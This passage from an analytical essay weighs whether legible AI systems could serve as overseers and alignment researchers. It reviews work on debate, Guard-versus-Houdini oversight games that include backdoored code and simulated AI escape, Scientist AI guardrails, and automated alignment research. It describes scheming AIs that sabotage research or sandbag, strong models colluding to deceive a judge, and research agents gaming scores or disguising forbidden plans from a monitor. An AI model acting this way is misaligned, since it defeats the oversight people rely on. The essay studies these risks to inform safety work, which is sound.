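| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked far less once a critic joined, mostly summarising the critic's opinion. The gap in solve rates doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since debate helped one pair separated by under 9 points but not another separated by 13.

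Where debate worked, it mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong answers. The rate of false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. That matters if the stronger system is trained on the judge's verdicts, because a false approval rewards bad reasoning. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, which helps an overseer with limited resources.

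The evidence is still narrow. Five pairs can suggest a rule but not establish it, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. A program could check the answers to every task, so the results don't show whether debate would help with the hospital's records.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that a legible system could act as a judge with help from a stronger critic. At present that critic would almost certainly be opaque, so the judge's reasoning could be fully open to inspection and still depend on which objections the critic chose to raise. Debate also works only if the two strong systems really oppose each other, and advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

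An honest-looking argument that is too long and tangled to check can also mislead a judge, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, meant to reduce this problem, but that work is theoretical.

A weaker judge may do better when stronger systems resolve their disagreement together than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two strong consultants work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus that the judge can verify. For one pair of consultants, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weakest judge may have found a stepwise agreement easier to follow than competing arguments. But a consensus gives the judge little protection against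 an error that both consultants share, and that risk grows if they were trained similarly.

### Scaling laws for oversight

None of these studies shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it, and had many language models play each role against the others.

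From the results they gave every model two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give an even chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one time in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general strength, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. They expected three stages. Below some minimum strength, a model can't really play the game. Above it, skill in the game rises steadily with general strength, then levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. A counting game with a known winning strategy showed all three stages. For the oversight games, the important stage was the rise, and its slope differed between the two roles.

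The last column below gives the estimated success rate of oversight if the Houdini were 400 points stronger in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11.

| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general strength | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find a hidden enemy through discussion | Helps both, but detection more than deception | 13.5% |
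| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a deliberate flaw in a program | Helps both, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI escaping in a simulated story | Helps the monitor, not the AI | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

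These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Each step is easier than overseeing the target directly, but every step has to succeed.

Two invented cases show when extra steps help. In both, the target is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, and skill in the game rises point for point with general strength. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the two players are equally strong, a single jump succeeds 50% of the time. Two jumps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% for both, and three do slightly worse than two. If the game favours neither side, a single jump succeeds 9% of the time, while two jumps succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% for both. Extra steps help only when the game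 favours the overseer, as proof checking does. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that Guards start with an advantage and gain more than Houdinis from extra strength.

Legibility would put an overseer at a disadvantage. If the legibility tax is 200 points and the newest opaque model is another 200 points ahead, the overseer faces the 400-point gap in the table. Legibility could also make the overseer easier to trust. Nested oversight needs a first Guard that people can rely on, and a legible system would be a natural candidate. The next Guard, however, would be an opaque system that had passed the first one's inspection, so only the first Guard would be legible. Making every Guard legible would require building legible systems almost as strong as the opaque target, which nested oversight was meant to make unnecessary.

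The figures could underestimate how well a legible overseer would do with better tools. The Guards mostly judged what the Houdinis said or wrote, and none could inspect a Houdini's internals. A Guard with that ability might start with a larger advantage, though nobody has measured that advantage in these games.

Some of the figures also depend heavily on the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest Houdinis didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate depends on attackers continuing to improve faster. Stronger attackers did better mostly because more of their flaws worked, and those working flaws were no harder to spot. The researchers also prompted the models to misbehave, and acting out an escape in a story is quite different from escaping.

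The overseer has to succeed again with each new generation of systems. If oversight has a probability p of failing permanently in each generation, the chance of keeping control through n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For illustration, if p is 10%, this chance drops below half at the seventh generation, and if p is 1%, it drops below half at the 69th.

### Scientist AI

The Guards in these games were ordinary language models with the same kinds of hidden faults that make the Houdinis worrying. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of overseer, called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

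It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, written as logical statements about causes and effects. It gives each theory a weight that rises with how well the theory predicts the data and falls exponentially with the theory's length:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

An inference machine then estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaging over all the theories according to their weights.

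To act as a guardrail for an AI agent, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to a specified harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent asks to run a script on a water company's server. Based on the evidence, the guardrail gives a 98% weight to the theory that this is routine maintenance, with a 0.1% chance of harm, and a 2% weight to the theory that the script will disable an alarm, with a 60% chance of harm. The weighted average is about 1.3%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the script. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and let it run.

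Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs three things at once: intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals. Removing any one should avoid most of the risk of losing control. A Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals and can affect the world only by answering questions. In training, each question has a single correct probability, which would leave the system no freedom to pick an answer that steers people. A real system would only approximate that ideal, though Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring it closer.

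Only part of this system is legible. People could read the theories and ask for the reasons behind each claim, but the inference machine is a neural network because exact calculation is usually infeasible, so they would have to take the weights and the final probability partly on trust. The system would not meet Riggs's standard of legible internals for high-stakes work.

Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the agent can't easily circumvent it. Their proposal therefore doesn't promise that a weak overseer can manage a strong agent. Their saving comes from leaving goals and actions out of the guardrail. If the guardrail used about as much computing power as the agent and checked everything it did, oversight would roughly double the total computing power needed. If legibility multiplied the guardrail's share by ten,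 the total would be about eleven times what the agent uses alone.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that there is no clear reason to use an untrusted system if a trusted one is as capable and costs about as much to run. It also argues, from theoretical results, that a Scientist AI filtering the requests to a more powerful agent could not reliably block every harmful one. In some situations, nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out.

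Bengio and colleagues answer the question about redundancy by describing the guardrail as a precaution against agents that others build. They would prefer that nobody built powerful agents, but they expect some developers to do so because companies and governments want systems that act. This reasoning makes sense for a regulator who can't prevent agents from existing, but it is less persuasive for a company deciding whether to pay for two equally capable systems.

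### From theory to a working guardrail

The 2025 proposal's modest short-term plan was to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate how badly a request could turn out. That system would inherit the opacity of the underlying model. The long-term plan was to train a system from scratch, which would avoid inheriting that opacity.

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested related guardrails in a simple simulation where an agent repeatedly chose between options, some of which could kill it. Guardrails with strict thresholds kept deaths at or near zero. With a threshold of 10%, the agent died often, even under a "cheating" guardrail that used the true probabilities. The threshold applies to each action separately, but the risks add up. Ten actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 65% chance of causing at least one disaster.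 A hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, would have a 63% chance of causing harm every day.

As a precaution, one version of the guardrail used the highest estimate of risk from a set of plausible theories. With some settings, it still usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing harm was 50%. This precaution protects people only if at least one theory in the set predicts the danger.

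*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) extends the theory of the Scientist AI. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. For a probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a prediction would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Doubling the risk from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by almost the same amount. The theorems limit the probability that training produces a predictor which, with its guardrail, raises the risk by more than a chosen amount.

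These guarantees cover only harm as the designers define it. Withholding an answer can also be dangerous, for example when a grid operator needs an instruction within seconds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that such cases need a separate analysis and a conservative default action.

A second line of work tries to make existing agents cautious instead of building a new kind of system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that discourage an agent from causing side effects with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Its protocol runs while the agent is in use and has formal guarantees. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble past ones, which may not hold for a more capable agent.

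### Concepts that the overseer lacks

Regardless of these details, legible oversight faces a worst-case objection. An overseer that models the world only in concepts people understand may have no concept for what makes a stronger system's plan dangerous. This is the ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues described, applied to the overseer.

Suppose the overseer examines 1,000 plans that look identical in its own terms, and ten of them are dangerous (the figures are invented). It assigns each plan a 1% risk, which is right on average and would be a good estimate if the stronger system chose a plan at random. But a stronger system that can tell the plans apart may have a reason to favour one of the ten, perhaps because the dangerous plans also score best on its task. The real risk could then be close to 100%, while the overseer still estimates 1%. People could not detect this problem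 from the overseer's past accuracy, because its estimates were good as long as the choice of plan didn't favour the dangerous ones.

One reply is that the overseer doesn't need every concept, only enough to recognise harm. People can describe a blackout or a death without knowing what caused it. This helps if the harm is visible and the overseer can wait for it, or if the system's actions are reversible. But to block a plan in advance, the overseer has to predict its results, which may require a concept the overseer lacks.

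Bengio and colleagues' design suggests a stronger reply. A Scientist AI can go beyond the concepts people have now. Its theories can include causes that nobody has observed and can be as long as necessary, although longer ones start with exponentially less weight. Scientists have introduced new concepts in much the same way, and others have learned them. But a language may be able to express an idea that no person can follow in practice. Lean can express every step of the Navier-Stokes proof, and mathematicians still struggled to learn from it. An overseer whose theories people couldn't follow might judge well, but people would again have to trust its verdict without understanding it.

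The overseer could also refuse whatever it can't model. In the example, it would reject all 1,000 plans, losing 990 good ones to stop ten bad ones. That could be worth it for a few irreversible actions. In ordinary work, it would remove much of the reason for using a stronger system, and a rival without such an overseer would keep the good plans. The overseer would also have to notice that it is missing something, which it can't tell from the 1% estimate.

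The most practical reply is to require the stronger system to justify each plan in terms the overseer can check. A formal proof does this completely, and debate does it partially. The translator method that Kim and Lee tested on school mathematics is another attempt. Plans with no checkable justification would not go ahead. The legible overseer wouldn't have to match the stronger system's knowledge, but the stronger system could use its extra knowledge only where it could produce such a justification. How much performance would be lost depends on how many of its best plans have one. For theorems in Lean, the share can be nearly all, but nobody has measured it for plans like the hospital's.

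## Can alignment research be left to legible systems?

Alignment research is the only one of the three proposed roles that could make the restriction unnecessary. A legible system that runs a grid or checks other systems is useful, but its work doesn't make legible systems easier to build. A legible system that did good alignment research might find easier ways to build legible systems, so that people could use them for more work, or ways to make opaque systems safe, so that people needed legible ones less.

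In the earlier example with invented figures, legible systems needed ten times as much compute as opaque ones, so having them do 2% of all work raised total compute by 18%. If research cut that multiple to 2, they could do 18% of the work for the same increase in compute, and at 1.18 they could do all of it.

In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky describes a similar hope for what he calls limited AI. Developers might make a system safer by leaving some information out of its training, giving it only short-term aims, or training it to write the code a particular person would write instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. Such systems might still be able to do a great deal of research on how to make AI safe without these limits. He also suggests combining systems, for example by having a slow one weigh hundreds of options for each line of code and training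 a fast one to imitate its choices. Legibility isn't on his list of limits, but it would serve the same purpose, since people would accept a weaker system now and use it to find out how to make stronger ones safe.

Karnofsky guesses that systems without limits will eventually be more powerful. He also cautions that a limited system that can do alignment research might do a lot of research on making AI more capable. The plan therefore works only if the leading developers put safety first until they can make the stronger systems safe, and he finds it very hard to predict whether they will.

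### Keeping pace with capability research

Alignment research is partly a contest, because its results are useful only if they arrive before developers build the systems they concern.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up research into making AI more capable. In the other, safe access to capable AI speeds up research into handling it safely. He is most scared of scenarios in which the first loop accelerates sharply while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce. A legible system that worked only slightly faster than people would not solve that problem.

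In an earlier essay, Carlsmith argues that, for safety, each developer's capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built so far) has to stay within its safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely). Alignment research extends the range, and restraint holds back the frontier. He notes that nobody yet knows how much keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible reduces its competitiveness, and that nobody can choose the answer. If the reduction is large, a developer that relies on legible AI researchers will extend its range slowly and have to hold back its frontier for longer.

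Capability research may also be easier to hand over to AI. Developers can often judge it by a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and if a training run fails, they can try again. Carlsmith points out that they might not get a second attempt if they wrongly accept an argument that a dangerous system is safe. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers can ultimately judge capability research by revenue but have only fallible human judgement for alignment research. The commenter concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

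Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation, suggests measuring the burden of safety work by the ratio, t, of the research effort needed to keep AI trustworthy to the effort needed to make it more capable. This ratio could be negligible, or it could be ten. A developer that splits a fixed budget between the two advances at 1/(1 + t) of its full speed, or two thirds if t is 0.5. If legible systems did the safety work and needed k times as much compute, the developer would advance at 1/(1 + tk) of its full speed. With t at 0.5 and k at 10 (invented figures), that would be a sixth. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because part of the safety budget goes to experiments, which need the same resources whoever designs them. A rival that skipped the safety work would keep its full speed.

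### A researcher that knows nothing about people

One of Karnofsky's examples of a limited system can help with alignment research but doesn't understand human psychology, so it can't manipulate anyone. Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI suggests that these two properties conflict.

STEM AI, the system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, would be much less able to trick people because it has no detailed model of them. Developers would use transparency tools to make sure that it never considers anything outside those subjects. That restriction also excludes alignment work, and STEM AI is the only one of Hubinger's 11 proposals that he rules out for such work. It could even make matters worse, because its discoveries might make advanced AI easier to build without making that AI more likely to be aligned. He suggests that STEM AI could instead work on whole brain emulation, the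 simulation of a human brain on a computer, which might help with alignment indirectly, but he doubts whether that is feasible.

Hubinger's objection concerns how much knowledge a system contains, not whether people can follow its workings. A system with readable reasoning or checkable outputs can contain as much knowledge about people as any other language model. The objection also doesn't apply to Scientist AI, the proposed overseer without goals, because its theories can cover human behaviour. It applies most directly to systems that are legible because their subject is narrow, such as the task-specific models Riggs has in mind for banking and the grid. It also applies to today's weight-sparse transformers, because they stay interpretable only at small sizes, and models that small can't hold much knowledge of any subject, including people.

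A system that knew nothing about people could still do some alignment research. It could help make sparse networks run efficiently on existing chips, keep neurons from falling out of use during training, and prove general statements about tensor networks. Progress on any of these open problems could lower the legibility tax, but people would still have to judge whether the resulting models were easier to understand.

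The rest of alignment research requires a system that understands people, and that knowledge could also help it mislead them. Legibility would then have to provide the protection that STEM AI gets from knowing little about people.

### Dividing the work into parts that people can check

Supporters of legible researchers can argue that alignment research doesn't need one brilliant system, as long as people can divide the work into parts and check each one. Carlsmith's account helps to show how far this could go. He sorts research by how people judge its results:

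- Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model gives in to jailbreaks.
- In what he calls normal science, experts ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a theory fits the data and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here, because people have reliable ways to check it.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question, so people can only think about it. Philosophy is his standard example, and he considers its record of agreement and clear progress much weaker.

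Much alignment research belongs to the first two groups, and Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating those. He would then use the automated researchers to test ways to supervise the conceptual work, such as debate between AI systems, and to study whether an AI that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

However, legibility helps least where work is easiest to check, as with formal proofs. If alignment research can be divided into checkable parts, that is a good reason to use AI for it, but a weak reason to use only legible systems. Their advantage would have to come from the conceptual work, which is harder to check.

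Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A police investigator may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so good. The same story would prove little if it came from a far more intelligent suspect. Similarly, if people could see what an AI was trying to do, they would have strong evidence that it was doing its best, even on questions where they couldn't assess the answer. Legible reasoning could supply some of this evidence if it was faithful, and legible internals could supply more. But an honest AI researcher can still be wrong, and seeing its intentions wouldn't reveal poor judgement.

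### What else has to go right

Carlsmith gives three conditions for automating alignment research safely. The first is that developers can evaluate the research. If they can't tell good research from bad, they may end up with work that was written to please them, that exploits flaws in the test, or that they don't know how to interpret.

The second condition concerns scheming, which occurs when an AI secretly works to gain power. A scheming AI doing research might sabotage its results, or hold back good ideas and appear less able than it is. Carlsmith sees three ways around this problem. Scheming might not arise in the systems developers want to use, developers might detect and prevent it, or they might get good research out of schemers anyway. He finds the last option "quite scary" because it relies heavily on checking the work itself.

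*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan in which developers build agents for empirical work, such as running experiments and designing tests, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming. The paper counts an agent as scheming only if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An agent that sometimes cheats on tasks could therefore pass this check and still produce unreliable research.

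The third condition is enough resources. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on, and automated researchers need time, money, staff and computing power. Legibility could help with the first two conditions, but it would make this one harder to meet, because legible automated researchers would need more compute for the same work.

### Does the researcher have to be the strongest system?

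Skeptics of reserving alignment research for legible systems could argue that only the strongest available system will have the necessary ideas or be able to understand the newest models. If so, a legible system would always be too weak for the job.

Carlsmith sets a lower target, an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could build the MVP first and then get faster help with the rest. On this view, an AI doing alignment research has to reach a fixed standard but needn't match the strongest system. That standard is very high for legible systems, though, and Carlsmith allows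 that even meeting it might not be enough to solve alignment.

In an essay, Redwood Research advises developers to rely on AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize power. AIs about as capable as top human experts might still run more than 30 times faster than people. A legible system could therefore be a good choice even if it were weaker than the strongest opaque system, provided it reached that minimum.

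People can also extend trust to an AI task by task. If AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategic choices, for example, people could make those choices until a later AI could take them over. This approach lies between two extremes. At one, which Redwood Research calls control, developers assume that the AI may be hostile and restrict it so that it couldn't do serious damage. At the other, full deference, they trust it with all the work and have no safeguards that would hold if it turned against them. The essay argues that avoiding deference becomes less competitive as AI improves, because people are too slow.

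If people defer to AI task by task, they could have opaque systems write code and run experiments that people can check, and have legible systems interpret the results and decide what to study next. People would read a legible system's reasoning on questions they could judge, and trust it on harder ones once it had done well. But eventually they would have to trust it on questions where they couldn't recognise a mistake.

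The hardest of these tasks is making the next generation of AI trustworthy. Redwood Research hopes that a good enough first generation would make each later one more aligned and wiser. It is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but uncertain how easy it would be. People could keep following the research only if each generation also made its successor legible, because they would lose that ability as soon as an opaque successor took over.

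### What research agents could do in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same opaque model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and had very different results. The agents had scores to improve in one study and an open question to answer in the other.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, four agents surveyed the research literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

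The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore score 75%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one test. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

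For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a further test that the agents had not seen or optimised for. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the group covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

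The comparison is biased in the agents' favour because they could test and revise their methods, whereas the human researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't present the result as a direct contest. In a fairer test of human guidance, they started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets of runs did about equally well.

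The check on general ability was also weak, because it could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The best methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 points.

One smaller experiment comes closer to the role reserved for legible systems, because a weaker system improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to align an early version of Opus 4.8. An automated audit then tested the model with simulated users and situations and scored its behaviour. The best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it worked on, scoring 156 to its 158 on a general index of capabilities. A legible system might be much further behind the model it had to align.

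Earlier agents had also done well on measurable problems. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent, with little human help, to reduce sycophancy, political bias and compliance with certain jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems without a score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has shifted from its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running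 the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's work.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

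The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers caught many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The automated reviewers' consistent criticism doesn't prove that they could recognise good research, because both papers were poor.

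Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the AI agents they studied, which gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents were largely honest researchers with poor judgement, and evidence about an AI's intentions would not reveal the poor judgement.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer systems.

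Correcting a measurable fault also depends on someone first finding it and building a test for it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An automated researcher could now work on that fault, but only because the incidents had revealed it. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Each attempt to correct them would take much longer than 30 minutes, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

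### What neither study tested

Neither study used a system designed to be legible, so neither shows how much research ability such a system would lose. Chen and colleagues came closest by requiring their agents to write a short paper before training a model, explaining the method and the reasons for it. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the results, and a second AI rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. People could therefore find out what each agent had done and its stated reasons, but the internals of the agents and of the AI that checked them remained opaque.

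The agents produced 1,601 methods. Reading even these papers would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, at half an hour each. If people can't read everything, a legible researcher needs other AIs to choose what people see, and those AIs need an overseer too.

The agents' readable reasoning helped expose cheating. After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' actions and reasoning and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents had imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any fault. But the count covers only the cheating the monitor noticed, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Developers can't assume that a stronger agent under more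 pressure to score well would write down its reasons so openly.

In the same study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. A legible agent that needed ten times as much compute would cost about $40 an hour, still far less than a person. At 100 times the compute, the low end of the estimate for weight-sparse models, it would cost about $400 an hour, and at 1,000 times, about $4,000. These figures assume that the legible agent could do the same work, but no legible system can yet do what Opus 4.8 did.

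A useful experiment would repeat both studies with a legible system and an opaque one on the same budget. Comparing their measurable faults would show how much worse the legible system did, and comparing their work on the open questions would show whether legibility let people correct its judgement. For example, when the persona agent abandoned its plan after five hours, a supervisor following its reasoning could have objected, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working almost alone.

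### Readable reasoning during a lead

A developer would have the best chance of using a slower but more legible AI researcher while the developer was ahead of its rivals. *AI 2027*, a work of fiction published in 2025, imagines this situation. Its writers developed the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they gave it two endings. In the first one they wrote, the race to build more powerful AI continues. In the other, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its lead to slow down. It stops relying on a more capable model that it can't trust and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English.

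*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a forum post about the story, describes Safer-1 as a misaligned researcher that people can control because they can follow its reasoning. OpenBrain also uses techniques meant to ensure that this written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decisions. AIs write all the code and do most of the thinking, while people read the experiment reports and safety arguments and debate what to do next. Hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AIs. Although people can read the model's reasoning, its internals remain opaque.

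The story assumes that a model can reason readably with little loss of speed. The commenter stanislavkrym says that Safer-1 is supposed to make AI research 20 times faster than it would be without AI, and doubts that a model with readable reasoning could do this. Fiction can't settle whether it could, and *AI 2027* itself compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war.

A real developer would also need a long enough lead. Redwood Research's essay tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% with a lead of about a month, but only if developers hand the work to AIs that are already well aligned. Building a legible researcher and earning that trust would take additional time. Governments could provide more time than any one company's lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for an international deal, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China,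 that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. A legible researcher working at a tenth of an opaque one's speed could do as much in ten years as the opaque one would in one.

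## Would opaque systems push legible ones out of the reserved roles?

A legible system can perform well and still lose its role. Buyers may want something cheaper or faster, and users may stop listening to it. A government that reserved the role for legible systems may drop the rule because a rival country never adopted one. Developers of opaque systems can also use the money and data from general use to improve them, which adds to each of these pressures.

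### Price and performance

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that restricted AI loses to unrestricted AI. He distinguishes tool AIs, which give people information, from agent AIs, which act. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, which would make it much safer. Gwern answers that agents will be worth more to their owners than tools and will also become more intelligent.

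The economic half of Gwern's argument relies on Amdahl's law: speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, no improvement to the program can more than double the speed of its decisions. Gwern therefore finds the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising. No profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop, so people struggle to work out what has gone wrong before the losses mount.

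By the same law, a slow check takes up a larger share of the total time as the software around it gets faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque planner takes 30 minutes to work out how to reroute power around a failed line, and staff take another 30 minutes to check the plan with a legible system. Skipping the check would halve the total from 60 minutes to 30. If a new planner needs only three minutes, skipping the check would cut the total from 33 minutes to three, an 11-fold reduction.

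However, tools and agents don't correspond neatly to legible and opaque systems, because a legible system could act by itself and an opaque one could merely give advice. Gwern's economic argument applies where legibility requires a person to read something before each decision, as in microscope AI, but it is much weaker where engineers verify a controller once and then let it run.

The value of extra speed to a buyer also varies within one industry. Pressure on legible systems would be greatest in work like grid-connection studies, which Hamann claims learned models could finish in minutes instead of months. A legible system that took a week might meet the same safety standard, but a utility trying to attract data centres would have a strong reason to buy the faster one. By contrast, the utility would gain little from making a protective device a thousand times faster if it already disconnects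 a faulty line in time.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he adds that "the pressure will always be there". People propose reserved roles for much the same reasons, so if he is right, the restriction would face constant pressure but would not be certain to collapse. He also cites a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who argued that AI tools for narrow domains would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler's argument applies better to a narrow job, such as setting reserve margins, than to overseeing a general system.

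### Revenue and data from general use

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and what to try next gets more from the same resources. His example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games of Go. Playing against itself then took it from professional level to well beyond any person, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in those games.

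He adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should match any tool and sometimes beat it. A similar proof seems to apply to legibility. Legible networks are a subset of all networks, so the best network of any kind is at least as good as the best legible one. But training doesn't find the best possible network, and requiring legibility can help people improve the one they have, as it did in Rudin's New York grid project.

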